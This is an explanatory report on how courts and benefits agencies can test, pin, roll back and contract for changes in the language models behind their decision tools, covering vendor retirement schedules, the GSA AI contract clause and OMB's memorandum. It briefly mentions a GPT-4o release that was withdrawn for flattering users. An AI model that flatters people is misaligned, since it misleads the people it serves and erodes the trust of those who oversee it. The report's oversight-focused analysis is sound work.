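To tell a real change from chance, staff have to run each case several times. Suppose the old version gets a file right in nine of ten runs and the new one in three of ten. Staff can pool the 20 results and shuffle the version labels many times. A gap that large would appear in only about 2 percent of shuffles. Xu and Wu used a similar check and counted a change only if the share of correct answers to a question moved by at least 20 percentage points. The model got reliably worse on 40 of the 300 prompts and reliably better on 32.

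Single runs were unreliable at detecting these changes. Across all of Xu and Wu's comparisons, single runs produced 175 negative flips, but only 87 were reliable regressions, and they missed another 115 reliable regressions. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, found a similar pattern with two small open models. A single run missed 42 percent of reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it flagged were noise.

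Repeated runs also reduce the number of cases an agency needs. If the noise floor is 6 percent for both versions, noise accounts for 0.06 of the 0.10 used for f in the formula. Averaging five runs per version cuts that part to 0.012, which lowers f to 0.052 and N from about 690 to about 360. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports a larger benefit on 164 programming problems, where averaging cut the smallest difference a paired test could reliably establish from 8 points to between 2 and 4.

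### Rare errors and many groups

Average accuracy is little help with errors an agency can hardly tolerate, such as telling a claimant that a review deadline is a day later than it is. If 300 different cases produce no such error, the true rate could still be near 1 percent, because a tool with a 1 percent error rate would pass all 300 about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Under what statisticians call the rule of three, the error rate is probably below 3 / N after N cases without a failure. An agency that sends 50,000 decision letters a year would give 500 wrong deadlines at a 1 percent error rate.

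Showing that the failure rate is below one in a thousand takes 3,000 test cases without a failure. That is feasible for deadlines, because a program can generate and check the cases, but much harder for omissions like the daughter's letter.

Testing groups of cases separately also raises the chance of a false alarm. If an agency tests 20 groups and accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in each, it has a 64 percent chance of at least one even when nothing has got worse (1 − 0.95²⁰). Dividing the 5 percent threshold by 20 fixes this but makes real harm harder to detect.

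Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated an update that pushed one of 32 groups slightly past the tolerated loss. A rule that approved any update without a detected harm approved this one in 99.7 percent of trials. A rule that required every group to pass a non-inferiority test approved it in 2.6 percent. The second rule needs no correction for the number of groups, because a harmful update can be approved only if it passes the test for the group it harms.

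Few agencies could gather enough test cases to apply that rule to every group. Twenty groups of 690 would require 13,800 cases, and even if the new version were equally good in every group, with an 80 percent chance of passing each test, it would have only about a 1 percent chance of passing all 20 (0.8²⁰). In Zhang and colleagues' own trial on a public dataset of digits, every update was rejected for lack of data. A more realistic plan is to require non-inferiority overall and in the two or three groups with the highest legal stakes, and have lawyers read the flips in the other groups.

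Staff may also adjust the instructions after a failed test and rerun the same cases. When Zhang and colleagues simulated testing 100 harmful candidates on the same data, at least one passed in 97.5 percent of trials. A second attempt therefore needs new cases or a stricter threshold set in advance.

### From test to release

Before anyone runs the new version, the agency writes down the margin, the groups, the scoring rules and the number of runs. Both versions then go through the regression suite in the **offline run**. If the new version fails, the old one stays in use.

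A version that passes moves to a **parallel run**, in which both versions process live files but caseworkers see only the old one's proposals. This tests the new version on the current mix of claims and scanned documents without affecting any decision. When both versions propose the same thing, they are either both right or both wrong, so a lawyer needs to review only the flips to compare them. With a 10 percent flip rate, the lawyer would need to decide about 69 of 690 files, without knowing which version proposed what. The comparison cannot reveal errors that both versions make.

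In a **limited release**, the new version begins to affect real claims. Assigning claims to it at random would give the cleanest evidence, but using it for one group, such as all claims filed in a particular week, is easier to defend, especially if a second caseworker checks every refusal.

The agency also needs stop conditions and a named person with the authority to act on them. One invented ruling or late deadline could be enough to trigger a stop. The agency can use the parallel run to set a limit for refusal rates, but the limit has to allow for repeated checks, because daily checks will eventually produce a false alarm.

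Rollback means restoring the old version together with the instructions and search settings written for it. It works only while the vendor still serves that version, so the contract has to keep it available long enough for all these stages. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of open-source applications, found that four in five moves away from retired models happened after the model was no longer available. An agency in that position cannot roll back, and can compare the new version only with old answers it has saved. Its fallback is to have caseworkers read the files themselves. Rollback also doesn't undo decisions made during the limited release, so staff need a list of the files to reopen.

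Sheng and Lu tested a partial rollback that sends only the riskiest 10 percent of requests to the old model. One of three examples they describe showed a clear gain, of 1.8 points. Their method mostly relies on data from inside the model, which vendors of hosted models rarely provide.

### Who should set the margin?

For an agency that decides 50,000 claims a year, a three-point margin means accepting up to 1,500 additional wrong proposals a year. Whether that is tolerable is a legal and political judgement, so the people responsible for the decisions should choose the margin, with legal advice. A statistician can tell them how many test cases each margin requires. The vendor should not choose the margin, because a wider one makes its update easier to approve.

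*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends setting the margin before seeing the data and basing it on a practical requirement instead of a round number. By that standard, the three-point margin used here is only an illustration. The choice depends heavily on context. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) describes a trial that used an eight-point margin to test lower doses and shorter courses of an antibiotic for children with pneumonia. That margin is not a precedent for benefits decisions, where a wrong refusal can leave someone without money for food.

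Wrong refusals and wrong awards also cause different harms, so the agency may want a separate, smaller margin for wrong refusals. A margin does not make any individual error lawful. A wrongly refused claimant can still appeal, however well the new version did on average.

Losses within the margin can also add up. If each of five updates lowers accuracy by just under three points, every one could pass while accuracy falls by almost 15 points in total. The agency should therefore set a minimum accuracy for every version, whatever the previous one scored.

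### What a small court can do

A court with 20 suitable files a month would need almost three years to collect 690. OpenAI promises six months' notice before most model retirements, and in that time the court would collect 120. With one run per version and a 10 percent flip rate, 120 cases are enough for a margin of about 7.2 points. With five runs per version and the noise floor assumed above, they are enough for a margin of about 5.2 points.

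The court can enlarge the sample by pooling cases with other courts that use the same tool and apply the same law. It can save lawyers' time by having them label only the cases where the old and new versions give different results, though it still has to run the same number of cases. It can also write six to ten test cases for each rule that leaves no room for discretion, which is enough to catch a version that ignores the rule altogether.

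An automatic grader can reduce the number of expert judgements a court needs, provided the court measures the grader's errors. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a customer-service tool. Three assessors graded a sample of answers by hand, including 55 to the company's own questions. On those questions, the best automatic grader accepted about 90 percent of right answers but also about 38 percent of wrong ones. After the researchers used these rates to correct the scores and widen the uncertainty ranges, one candidate still scored better than the old model, by an estimated 9.8 points, with a 90 percent range of 4.2 to 16.2. The method worked because the improvement was large, and it would be much less useful to a court trying to rule out a three-point loss.

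If the court can't test for a margin small enough to defend, it can keep the old version while the vendor still offers it. Once the vendor withdraws it, the court can limit the new version to tasks where someone reads the original documents anyway, and collect flips from a parallel run until it has enough cases to decide.

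## Can a court or agency stay on a fixed model version?

A court or agency can usually stay on one model version for a year or more, but the vendor decides when to retire it. Some vendors promise six months' notice and others 60 days. Google has begun redirecting requests for certain old models to newer ones. A customer can also lose a version early if the company that built its tool drops that version, or if the government bans the vendor.

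### What pinning fixes

To pin a version, whoever configures the tool enters the version's exact name instead of an alias and turns off automatic upgrades. The second step is easy to miss on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Varshney (2026), a moderator on Microsoft's staff, told a customer that a deployment created with the default policy moves to a newer version when one becomes the default. Microsoft also offers a setting that keeps the old version until it retires and then upgrades automatically, and another that never upgrades, so the tool stops working on the retirement date.

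Never upgrading is probably the safest choice for the claims assistant. If the tool stops working, caseworkers notice at once and read the files themselves, though claimants wait longer. After an automatic upgrade, the assistant keeps proposing awards and refusals using a version that the agency may not have tested.

Pinning a model version fixes its weights but little else. Microsoft says that a generally available model's interface also stays fixed, and that security patches to the software running it do not affect outputs. But Anthropic says it may change the filters and sampling logic around a fixed model. Facchini also presents evidence that GPT-4.1 changed while its dated version name stayed the same, which is another reason to keep running the regression suite on a pinned version.

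The agency can freeze some of the other layers itself by keeping dated copies of its instructions and search settings. It can't freeze the document index, because new rulings have to be added, and each addition can change a proposal. Suppose the search passes the ten most relevant documents to the model, and a batch of new guidance pushes the September 2024 ruling on spoken help from eighth place to twelfth. The ruling no longer reaches the model, and the assistant starts proposing refusals even though the model hasn't changed.

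Vendors can also withdraw features that a pinned tool depends on. OpenAI let customers store instructions on its servers, but scheduled that feature to end on November 30, 2026. An agency that kept its definition of "help" there had to move it into its own code. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company removed the temperature setting for every model in the October 21, 2026 version of its interface. A tool that relies on this setting has to pin the older interface as well as the model.

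### How long each vendor keeps a version

The table compares the vendors' published policies, including those from Google Cloud and AWS's *Model lifecycle*. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, rents out other companies' models as well as its own. The lifetimes for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google come from models they have recently retired or scheduled for retirement.

| Where the customer rents the model | Notice | Lifetime | After the retirement date |
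|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months; 3 for specialised variants; as little as 2 weeks for previews | About 12 to 29 months | Requests fail |
| Anthropic | 60 days | About 12 to 15 months | Requests fail |
| Google, developer service | Between none and 29 days in autumn 2026 | 8 weeks to 17 months | Requests may go to a newer model |
| Google Cloud, enterprise platform | Date announced once the next stable version is out | About 12 to 16 months | Requests fail |
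| Microsoft Azure | 60 days, with the date set at launch | 18 months | Tool upgrades or stops, depending on its type and settings |
| AWS | 6 months for most models, 45 days for some | At least 12 months for models launched before September 7, 2026; varies for newer ones | Requests fail |

The same model version can retire on different dates on different platforms. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic notified customers that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on November 30, 61 days later. The recommended replacement, Claude Sonnet 5.5, had probably launched two days before the notice, since Anthropic promises to keep it until at least September 28, 2027 and normally sets such dates a year after launch. Customers who rent Sonnet 4.5 through AWS can keep it in most regions until April 8, 2027, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, but they should expect higher prices from January 8.

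Published policies also don't guarantee the full notice period. OpenAI gave the full six months' notice for GPT-5. But on October 14, 2026, it announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027, three months later, and listed no safety or compliance reason for the shorter notice. A customer on the OpenAI Developer Community forum complained that the shutdown came "without required notice".

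Staff who use ChatGPT itself get even less time. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT on February 13 but keep them available to developers. It said business and enterprise customers could keep using GPT-4o in their own customised chatbots until April 3.

Preview versions are a poor basis for any decision tool. In *Regarding the deprecation schedule for gemini-3.1-flash-lite-preview on the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, a customer whose system used a preview model's output as a strict decision criterion asked Google how long the model would remain available, because even minor changes in the output posed a serious risk. Google shut that preview down on its developer service 18 days after announcing the shutdown date.

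Notice is useful only if the customer can test the replacement in time. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, points out that knowing when a model disappears does not tell a customer whether its successor can do the job. An agency should keep its regression suite on its own machines, because the testing tools may disappear too. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation service to close on November 30, the day Sonnet 4.5 retired.

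### When a fixed name leads to a different model

Pinning works only if a model name keeps referring to the same model, and on Google's developer service it no longer always does. On October 8, 2026, Google announced that requests for gemini-3.7-flash, released eight weeks earlier, were now going to gemini-3.8-flash. Google also redirected requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro on December 1 and will do the same for Gemini 4 Argon, released in October, on December 15, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. On September 18, Google had written that the 2.5 models were not deprecated and that it would serve them "until further notice".

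In December 2025, Google's *Gemini deprecations* still defined a shutdown as turning a model off completely. A shutdown is inconvenient, but staff find out about it because a tool that calls the missing model returns an error. If Google instead redirects the request to a different model, the claims assistant keeps processing files as usual, and staff have to read the release notes or compare answers over time to discover the change.

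An agency can avoid some of this by choosing a different Google service. In mid-November, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* still listed Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.5 Flash as available, although the developer service had redirected requests for both since October.

### Government clouds

US agencies often have to rent models through separate government clouds, which offer fewer versions and get them later. In May 2026, the newest OpenAI model on the schedule for Azure Government was GPT-5.1, from November 2025. AWS GovCloud, Amazon's equivalent, got GPT-5.4 in June, according to AWS (2026). Security approvals can also name individual versions. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock models get FedRAMP High and DoD IL-4/5 approval* (2025) lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet v1, Claude 3 Haiku and two sizes of Llama 3, so an agency that needs this approval cannot assume a successor has it.

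Azure Government customers also get less time to test. In its commercial cloud, Microsoft releases a replacement about 90 days before the old version retires, but in Azure Government only about 30 days before. If the replacement arrives late, Microsoft extends the old version so that customers still get 30 days with both. An agency that is not allowed to send claimants' files to the commercial cloud could first run its regression suite there on the test files with fictitious names, then use the 30 days in Azure Government for a parallel run on live files.

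Automatic upgrades can put commercial and government customers on different models. When the May 2024 version of GPT-4o retired on March 31, 2026, Microsoft moved standard deployments in its commercial cloud to GPT-5.1, and those in Azure Government to GPT-4.1 where a matching offering existed. Government customers who left automatic upgrades on could have moved from a model that followed the Wyoming rule in Posner and Saran's experiment to one that ignored it. Good instructions or a document search might have prevented this error in a real tool, but customers would have had to test the tool to find out.

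Government customers can sometimes keep a version longer. Schedules from spring 2026 listed GPT-4.1 as retiring on October 14, 2026 in Microsoft's commercial cloud and on October 14, 2027 in Azure Government.

### Companies between the vendor and the user

Most courts and many agencies buy a finished tool, and the company that sells it can drop a model long before the model's own vendor does. On July 31, 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that its programming assistant, Copilot, would stop offering Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 1. Anthropic had not yet announced the model's retirement and went on serving it for three more months. T-Systems' *Scheduled for Retirement* lists November 30, 2026 as the last day for Claude Sonnet 5 in the German IT company's AI service, although Anthropic promises to serve that model until at least June 30, 2027.

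An intermediary that sells access to a model can retire a version before the model vendor does, but it usually cannot keep the version available longer, because it does not control the vendor's retirement dates. An agency buying this way therefore needs both the intermediary's and the vendor's dates, and has to plan for the earlier date.

A court also needs to know which model the tool uses. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, a law firm's briefing for federal contractors, notes that some systems choose a model for each response without the user's input. If a legal research product works this way, a court cannot stay on a fixed version unless the company discloses the versions it uses and lets the customer restrict them. The court should ask for a list of the dated versions behind each function, such as search, summaries and drafting, because one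 product may use a different model for each.

### The federal order to stop using Anthropic

A government order can end access to every version of a vendor's models, whatever their retirement dates. The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's model for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic wanted to rule out some lawful uses. The dispute led to President Trump's order of February 27, 2026. Burr & Forman reports that the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and that agencies had six months to stop using Anthropic's models.

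Six months is about three times the notice Anthropic gave for retiring Sonnet 4.5, but the agency has to move every tool built on the banned vendor at the same time, using the same lawyers and engineers. It also cannot roll back if the new version turns out to be worse, because the order forbids the old one.

A forced swap can also leave an agency on a model that will soon be retired. When the State Department had to replace the Claude model behind its chatbot, StateChat, it switched to GPT-4.1, which was more than five months older. OpenAI will stop serving GPT-4.1 in January 2027, although Microsoft planned to keep it in Azure Government until October 2027. If StateChat still runs on GPT-4.1, the department will soon have to switch models again.

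Lifting such an order would not by itself restore the old arrangement. An agency that wanted to return to Sonnet 4.5 could no longer get it from Anthropic, and AWS does not accept new customers for it. The agency would have to test a newer Claude model from the beginning, much as it would test any other vendor's model.

### Choosing an arrangement

An agency that pins a model for a long time keeps the old version's mistakes after a better one is available. If the pinned model fails to apply a binding rule, it will keep failing until someone adds a workaround or changes the model. In spring 2026, Anthropic also warned that deprecated models were likely to be less reliable than active ones. Microsoft reserves the right to retire a model early in an emergency, so a security problem can end the pin without the usual notice.

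The law also changes, so an ageing model depends more and more on the document search for recent rulings. An agency that skips several generations has to deal with all the changes at once. For example, OpenAI recommends replacing the 2024 versions of GPT-4o with GPT-6 Luna.

Pinning a model version gives an agency time to test a change before adopting it, but the agency has to use that time. If it starts testing when the retirement notice arrives, a 60-day period leaves little room for an offline run, a parallel run and a limited release, and the agency can't roll back once the old version is retired. It is better to test each plausible successor at launch. An agency on Sonnet 4.5 could have begun testing Sonnet 5 in the summer of 2026, switched to it in the autumn, and kept it until at least the following June, instead of rushing to approve Sonnet 5.5. A contract can also give the agency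 rights to notice and early access.

Always using the newest version avoids old faults, but few public bodies could keep up with the testing. Google released Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash between May 19 and September 2, 2026. An agency that needs about 690 test cases to approve a version would have had to run that test four times in three and a half months. Using the newest version is reasonable for tasks such as tidying up internal emails, where the user can easily see and correct a mistake.

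The only way for an agency to remove the retirement date is to host an open-weight model, downloading the weights and running them on machines it controls. A February 2026 draft of federal contract terms would have barred contractors from using foreign AI systems, but US companies, including OpenAI and NVIDIA, also publish open-weight models. AWS's *OpenAI GPT OSS and NVIDIA Nemotron Models Available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced several of them for GovCloud.

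However, renting an open-weight model does not have the same effect. On September 30, 2026, AWS gave notice that it would remove many of them, including Llama 4 and some NVIDIA models, from its listed regions in March 2027. Chauvin and colleagues also found that nearly all the changes they suspected were in rented open-weight models. An agency that hosts its own model has to keep the serving software and type of chip unchanged, as well as the weights, and its staff become responsible for security. That is a lot of work for a small court, but it is easier to justify for a large agency with one narrow task that an older model does well, or where someone may need to rerun a decision years later.

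A second vendor whose model the agency has already tested gives the best protection against a ban or sudden shutdown. Whenever the agency approves a version for daily use, it also runs the regression suite on another company's model, with instructions written for that model. This roughly doubles the testing, so it makes the most sense where an interruption would leave people without money or a hearing.

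A court or agency has to be using its standby version before it needs to switch to it. Microsoft closes a version to new customers 12 months after launch and counts each Azure subscription separately, so one department may be refused a version that another already runs. Once AWS has announced a version's retirement, customers may lose access after 15 days without using it, and this can include an old version that an agency was keeping for a rollback. Sending a few test cases to each standby version every week should keep it available and could also help staff notice if its answers change.

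## What can a procurement contract require of the vendor?

A procurement contract can require a vendor to report harmful changes, let the agency try a new model before the vendor withdraws the old one, allow tests on the live system, and record which model handled each request. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing for much of the federal government, includes all of these duties in a standard clause, GSAR 552.239-7001. But the vendor has to report a harmful change only once it identifies the change, and several of the other duties require only that the vendor make an effort.

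GSA's AI clause became mandatory for new contracts on October 19, 2026. It is a class deviation, a departure from GSA's own regulations that serves as policy until GSA withdraws it or makes a formal rule. Contracting officers, who sign for the government, can also add it to existing contracts (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

The GSA's AI contract clause applies when the government buys a chatbot, an agent, a document tool or a similar system in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The clause would cover the claims assistant but not a reoffending score calculated with an ordinary statistical formula, so an agency that buys such a score has to write its own terms.

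### Notice of a harmful change

The clause binds the contractor, the company that signs the contract, which is often a tool builder and not the model's vendor. The contractor must notify the agency within seven days of identifying a material change that increases bias, weakens guardrails or makes answers worse or less truthful. Zava adds that the notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any negative effects found. These details would help the claims agency decide which files to rerun.

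The notice requirement is weak because the seven days run from identification rather than from the change itself. Anthropic's routing bug began on August 5, 2025, and the company announced on September 12 that it had found the causes. If September 12 counts as the date of identification, a notice sent on September 19 would have been on time, 45 days after the first misdirected requests. An agency that decides 50,000 claims a year would have decided about 6,200 in those 45 days. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days of releasing it, so a notice sent on time could have arrived after the withdrawal.

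A contractor can report only the harm it detects. Anthropic's 100-word limit on Claude Code's replies passed weeks of internal testing, so a seven-day rule would not have produced a notice during that time. The rule also may not cover updates that improve the model overall. In the cooking-allowance example, the new version was more accurate overall, so a contractor could honestly conclude that nothing had got worse, even though ten people who qualified now faced a refusal.

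The June 2026 draft of the clause would also have required contractors to give at least 30 days' written notice before any planned material change, including adding or replacing a model, as quoted in the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). Neither Zava nor Will mentions this duty when describing the final clause, so an agency should check its own contract for it and add it if it is missing.

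A good advance-notice clause would cover changes to the weights, the model an alias points to, the instructions, the document search and the filters, whether or not the contractor expects a change to cause harm. The agency would still need the seven-day rule, because a contractor can't give advance notice of a bug.

### Time with both versions

Before discontinuing or replacing a model, the contractor must use reasonable efforts to give the agency access to the successor and its documentation while the old model is still running. The minimum overlap is 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. During that time, staff can run the same files through both versions and find the answers that changed.

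An agency that handles 50,000 claims a year receives 690 files in about five days, which leaves time for lawyers to decide the ones on which the versions disagree. A court with 20 suitable files a month would collect 20 in the longer period and about ten in the shorter one, so it would depend almost entirely on test cases it had already built. Zava likewise says that a customer without its own test suite can only wait for the evaluation window to end.

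"Reasonable efforts" does not guarantee access. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), had the same two periods and did not define "major" or "minor". Version numbers are a poor guide to which changes are major. In Posner and Saran's experiment, the apparently minor change from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 reversed every decision under the Wyoming rule. An agency could avoid disputes over the terms by defining any change to the model's weights as major.

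The agency's options are less clear if the new version fails its tests. Zava describes a right to try the new version but not a right to keep the old one. The government can suspend use of the tool at any time, but caseworkers would then have to read every file themselves. To be able to refuse an update, the agency also needs a term that keeps the old version available until the agency accepts the new one, and for a set period afterwards in case it has to roll back. Zava also suggests settling in advance when the evaluation period starts and which address staff will use to reach the new version.

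### When another company controls the retirement

The duties are weaker when the contractor does not control the model's retirement. It must then pass on the upstream company's notice within five business days of receiving it, and make best efforts to provide the successor model as soon as it is available. Courts mostly buy finished tools built on someone else's model, so this rule would probably apply to them most often.

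How much time the five-day rule leaves customers depends on the upstream company. Anthropic gave 61 days' notice before retiring Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a contractor following the rule would have left its customers at least 54 days. But Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash before announcing the change. Even if a contractor had forwarded the announcement the same day, its customers would already have been using an untested model.

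A contractor should not be able to use the weaker rule for its own decisions. GitHub removed Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its programming assistant three months before Anthropic retired the model. A contractor that did the same would presumably owe its customers the full 30 days, because the upstream company had not forced the change. Zava recommends asking for the upstream notice and the contractor's migration dates, which would also let an agency check who made the decision.

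### Tests on the live system

The government can run its own automated benchmarks on the system as its staff use it, and the contractor must make best efforts to supply the tools and interfaces for this. This is probably the most valuable term for change control because it does not depend on the contractor noticing or admitting a problem. If the claims agency ran its regression suite every week, it could catch a new length limit or a broken document search as well as a new model.

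The clause Will quotes lets the government test for bias, truthfulness and safety, for "unsolicited ideological content", and for anything else the government chooses. The last item is broad enough to include invented rulings and late deadlines. The clause also overrides conflicting commercial terms, including those a user accepts by clicking. That should help with the benchmarking restrictions that Abraham and Bucknall found in six of nine companies' terms. A restriction in the tool builder's contract with the model vendor is harder to remove because the agency is not a party to that contract.

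The agency also has to protect its test cases. The March draft gave the government ownership of benchmarks and test data, barred contractors from training models on them, and allowed the government to withhold them. The June draft required the government to give the contractor enough information to fix an alleged performance problem, according to the law firm PilieroMazza. An agency that divides its test suite into shared and hidden cases could meet this requirement by describing the error and supplying examples from the shared cases.

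If the contractor does not fix the problem, the agency can suspend the tool or end the contract. After a termination for cause, the contractor is liable for the costs of taking the system out of service, up to 25 percent of the affected order's value. An agency that also wants the contractor to pay for rerunning old files and reopening wrong decisions should add that requirement to the order.

### A record of the steps

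The contractor has to provide a summary of the steps the system recorded while producing an answer, including which model a router chose, which sources the search retrieved and whether any human reviewer had access. Staff must be able to retrieve this summary through a documented interface. If the claims assistant started proposing refusals for people who need spoken help, the summaries could show that the search had stopped finding the September 2024 ruling. Staff would then know to repair the search before looking for a fault in the model.

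The duty covers only steps that the system performs and records. If a required function does not exist when the contract begins, the contractor may develop it on a best-effort basis and offer an alternative in the meantime. The stricter March draft required the reasons for each routing decision, with links to the sources and relevant excerpts. The final clause also states that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". An agency can use the summary to find out what the assistant read, but not to prove why it proposed a refusal.

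A routing record that contains only an alias would not identify the model, so the agency should ask for every record to include the dated model version and the version of the instructions. The agency also has to export the records before the contract ends, because the contractor must then delete government data unless the agency directs otherwise in writing.

### How the clause changed between drafts

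GSA released its first draft on March 6, 2026, a revised draft on June 17, and the final clause in late September. The periods for trying a successor and for reporting harmful changes stayed the same in all three versions, but other terms changed considerably.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any contract for AI capabilities | Contracts in which a language model processes government data, except through common products such as word processors | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature, including document tools |
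| Duty concerning other companies in the supply chain | Contractor answers for their compliance | Due diligence in choosing and overseeing them | Best efforts at due diligence |
| Government's right to suspend use | Until the contractor resolves performance issues | Until the contractor resolves performance issues | At any time |
| Contractor's liability for decommissioning costs | No cap | Cap left for the contracting officer to fill in | 25 percent of the affected order |

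Industry objected mainly to duties that a contractor could not fulfil alone. The Coalition, whose members sell to the government, argued that a company using someone else's model cannot obtain advance notice of changes and often learns of them only if the vendor publishes release notes. It asked GSA to require no more than reasonable efforts, and only for changes the contractor knew about or could reasonably discover. The software industry group BSA also complained that contractors cannot "flow up" requirements to model developers. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule.

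This objection has merit, even though the Coalition has an interest in lighter duties, and the five-day rule for upstream retirements partly answers it. A contractor cannot report a silent update it has not noticed, but it can test its own product and knows when it rewrites its own instructions. The Coalition says that contractors can document how they configure prompts, validate document search and sample outputs. An agency could therefore reasonably demand advance notice of changes to those parts of the product, with no exception for upstream companies.

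In June, GSA also asked whether the draft dealt with foreign control of models, where changes "could covertly affect Government Data, outputs, or decisions" without any change of contractor. The Coalition replied with questions about open-source models that have foreign contributors. It did not suggest how to detect a covert change. Detecting one would probably require tests like those the clause allows the government to run.

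The March draft required models to follow "unbiased AI principles", including political neutrality, and gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma. The Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and two other civil society groups criticised these principles in a joint letter. GSA removed most of the principles and now asks contractors to use reasonable efforts to make models prioritise accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty.

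Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026) reports that Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the result a significant improvement but thought officials could still try to "force the hand of a vendor". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said she did not know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. These concerns also matter for model updates, because if a vendor retrained a shared model to satisfy one agency's idea of neutrality, the answers could change for every court that rents it.

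### The federal memorandum and the EU's model clauses

Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* explains that GSA drafted the clause under Memorandum M-25-22, in which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies to include certain terms in AI contracts. The April 2025 memorandum calls for terms on data rights, protection against dependence on one vendor, regular performance monitoring and notice before a vendor adds new AI features. It leaves the wording to agencies and sets no minimum period for trying a successor model. It applies only to executive agencies, not to courts or state governments.

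In the European Union, public buyers can use voluntary model contractual clauses for AI, updated in March 2025. There is one version for systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk and a lighter one for other systems. The high-risk version turns many of the Act's requirements, such as documentation, logging and human oversight, into contractual duties that the buyer can enforce. Its main purpose is to keep the system compliant, while GSA's clause deals more directly with the weeks around a model's replacement. A European benefits agency could combine the two by attaching the EU clauses and adding its own terms on advance notice, a period of overlap between versions and the right to refuse an update.

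### Bargaining power, courts and state agencies

Few public bodies buy as much as GSA, and even GSA settled for "reasonable" or "best" efforts on access to successor models and testing tools. The Coalition says the major model companies sell on standard terms they will not negotiate and do not write separate compliance statements for each customer. It proposes that GSA negotiate with these companies itself and publish a list of those that accept government terms. That would apply the government's buying power to the companies that schedule model retirements, though it would also relieve tool builders of a difficult task.

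Microsoft already gives Azure Government customers 30 days with both the old and new versions, which matches GSA's minimum for a major version. Vendors can evidently provide an overlap, so an agency has good reason to ask for a firm promise of one instead of reasonable efforts.

Federal courts and some state bodies may be able to use GSA's terms directly. The March draft defined "Government" as any entity allowed to obtain procurement services through GSA under two federal statutes. Those statutes cover federal courts and let state and local governments buy information technology from GSA's schedules, which are catalogues of pre-negotiated contracts. GSA planned to add the clause to its main schedule on November 6, 2026. A state court or benefits agency ordering from the schedule should check that its order contains the clause and that the final definition still covers it, and should expect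 to enforce the terms itself.

A public body that buys elsewhere can copy the wording, as Zava recommends private companies do, but it may have to choose which terms to press for. A small court could start with those that cost a tool builder little: dated version names, copies of notices from upstream suppliers, permission to run tests, and warning before changes to instructions or document search. Keeping an old model in service costs more, and a tool builder can promise to do so only for as long as the model's vendor supplies that model.

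The court should also test these rights during a pilot, before it depends on the tool. Staff can run their test cases through the live product, retrieve the record of one answer and check whether it includes the model version. If the supplier cannot produce that record, the court still has time to change the contract or choose another product.

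## What must US federal agencies do when a deployed model changes?

A US federal agency must reassess a high-impact AI tool after an update that makes earlier evaluations, staff training or documentation misleading. It must also monitor the tool for changes and stop using it if it does not meet the minimum requirements. But the agency writes its own rules for reassessment, and nothing clearly requires it to finish the reassessment before the new model goes live. None of these duties apply if the agency decides that the tool's output is not a principal basis for decisions.

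The duties come from *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), known as Memorandum M-25-21, which the director of OMB addressed to the whole executive branch, including independent regulators, in April 2025. It covers immigration judges, who work for the Justice Department, but not state governments or the federal courts, which make their own rules. It also excludes national security systems and exempts intelligence agencies from the duties for high-impact AI.

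The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a claimant can't sue merely because an agency skipped a reassessment. The omission might still help show that a decision was arbitrary under other law.

### When is a tool high-impact?

AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on certain interests. These include civil rights, privacy, health, safety, and access to employment, housing, critical government services and other programs. The claims assistant would meet this definition if it belonged to a US federal agency and caseworkers relied on its proposals.

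OMB also lists uses that it presumes to be high-impact. For benefits, the list covers deciding applications, checking whether people still qualify, detecting fraud and imposing penalties. It also covers risk assessments of foreign nationals who want to enter or stay in the country, including in asylum and detention cases. In law enforcement, it covers determinations about reoffending, sentencing, parole, bail and pretrial detention. The memorandum does not cover judges, so the law enforcement category matters mostly to bodies such as the Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, which supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, D.C. The list also includes translation that directly informs an agency's decision.

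The presumption is weaker than it looks because, read literally, it covers only AI that "serves as a principal basis" for a decision. An agency therefore has to answer the hardest question in the definition before the presumption applies. OMB does not define "principal basis" and says only that a tool can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision.

### What the agency has to do

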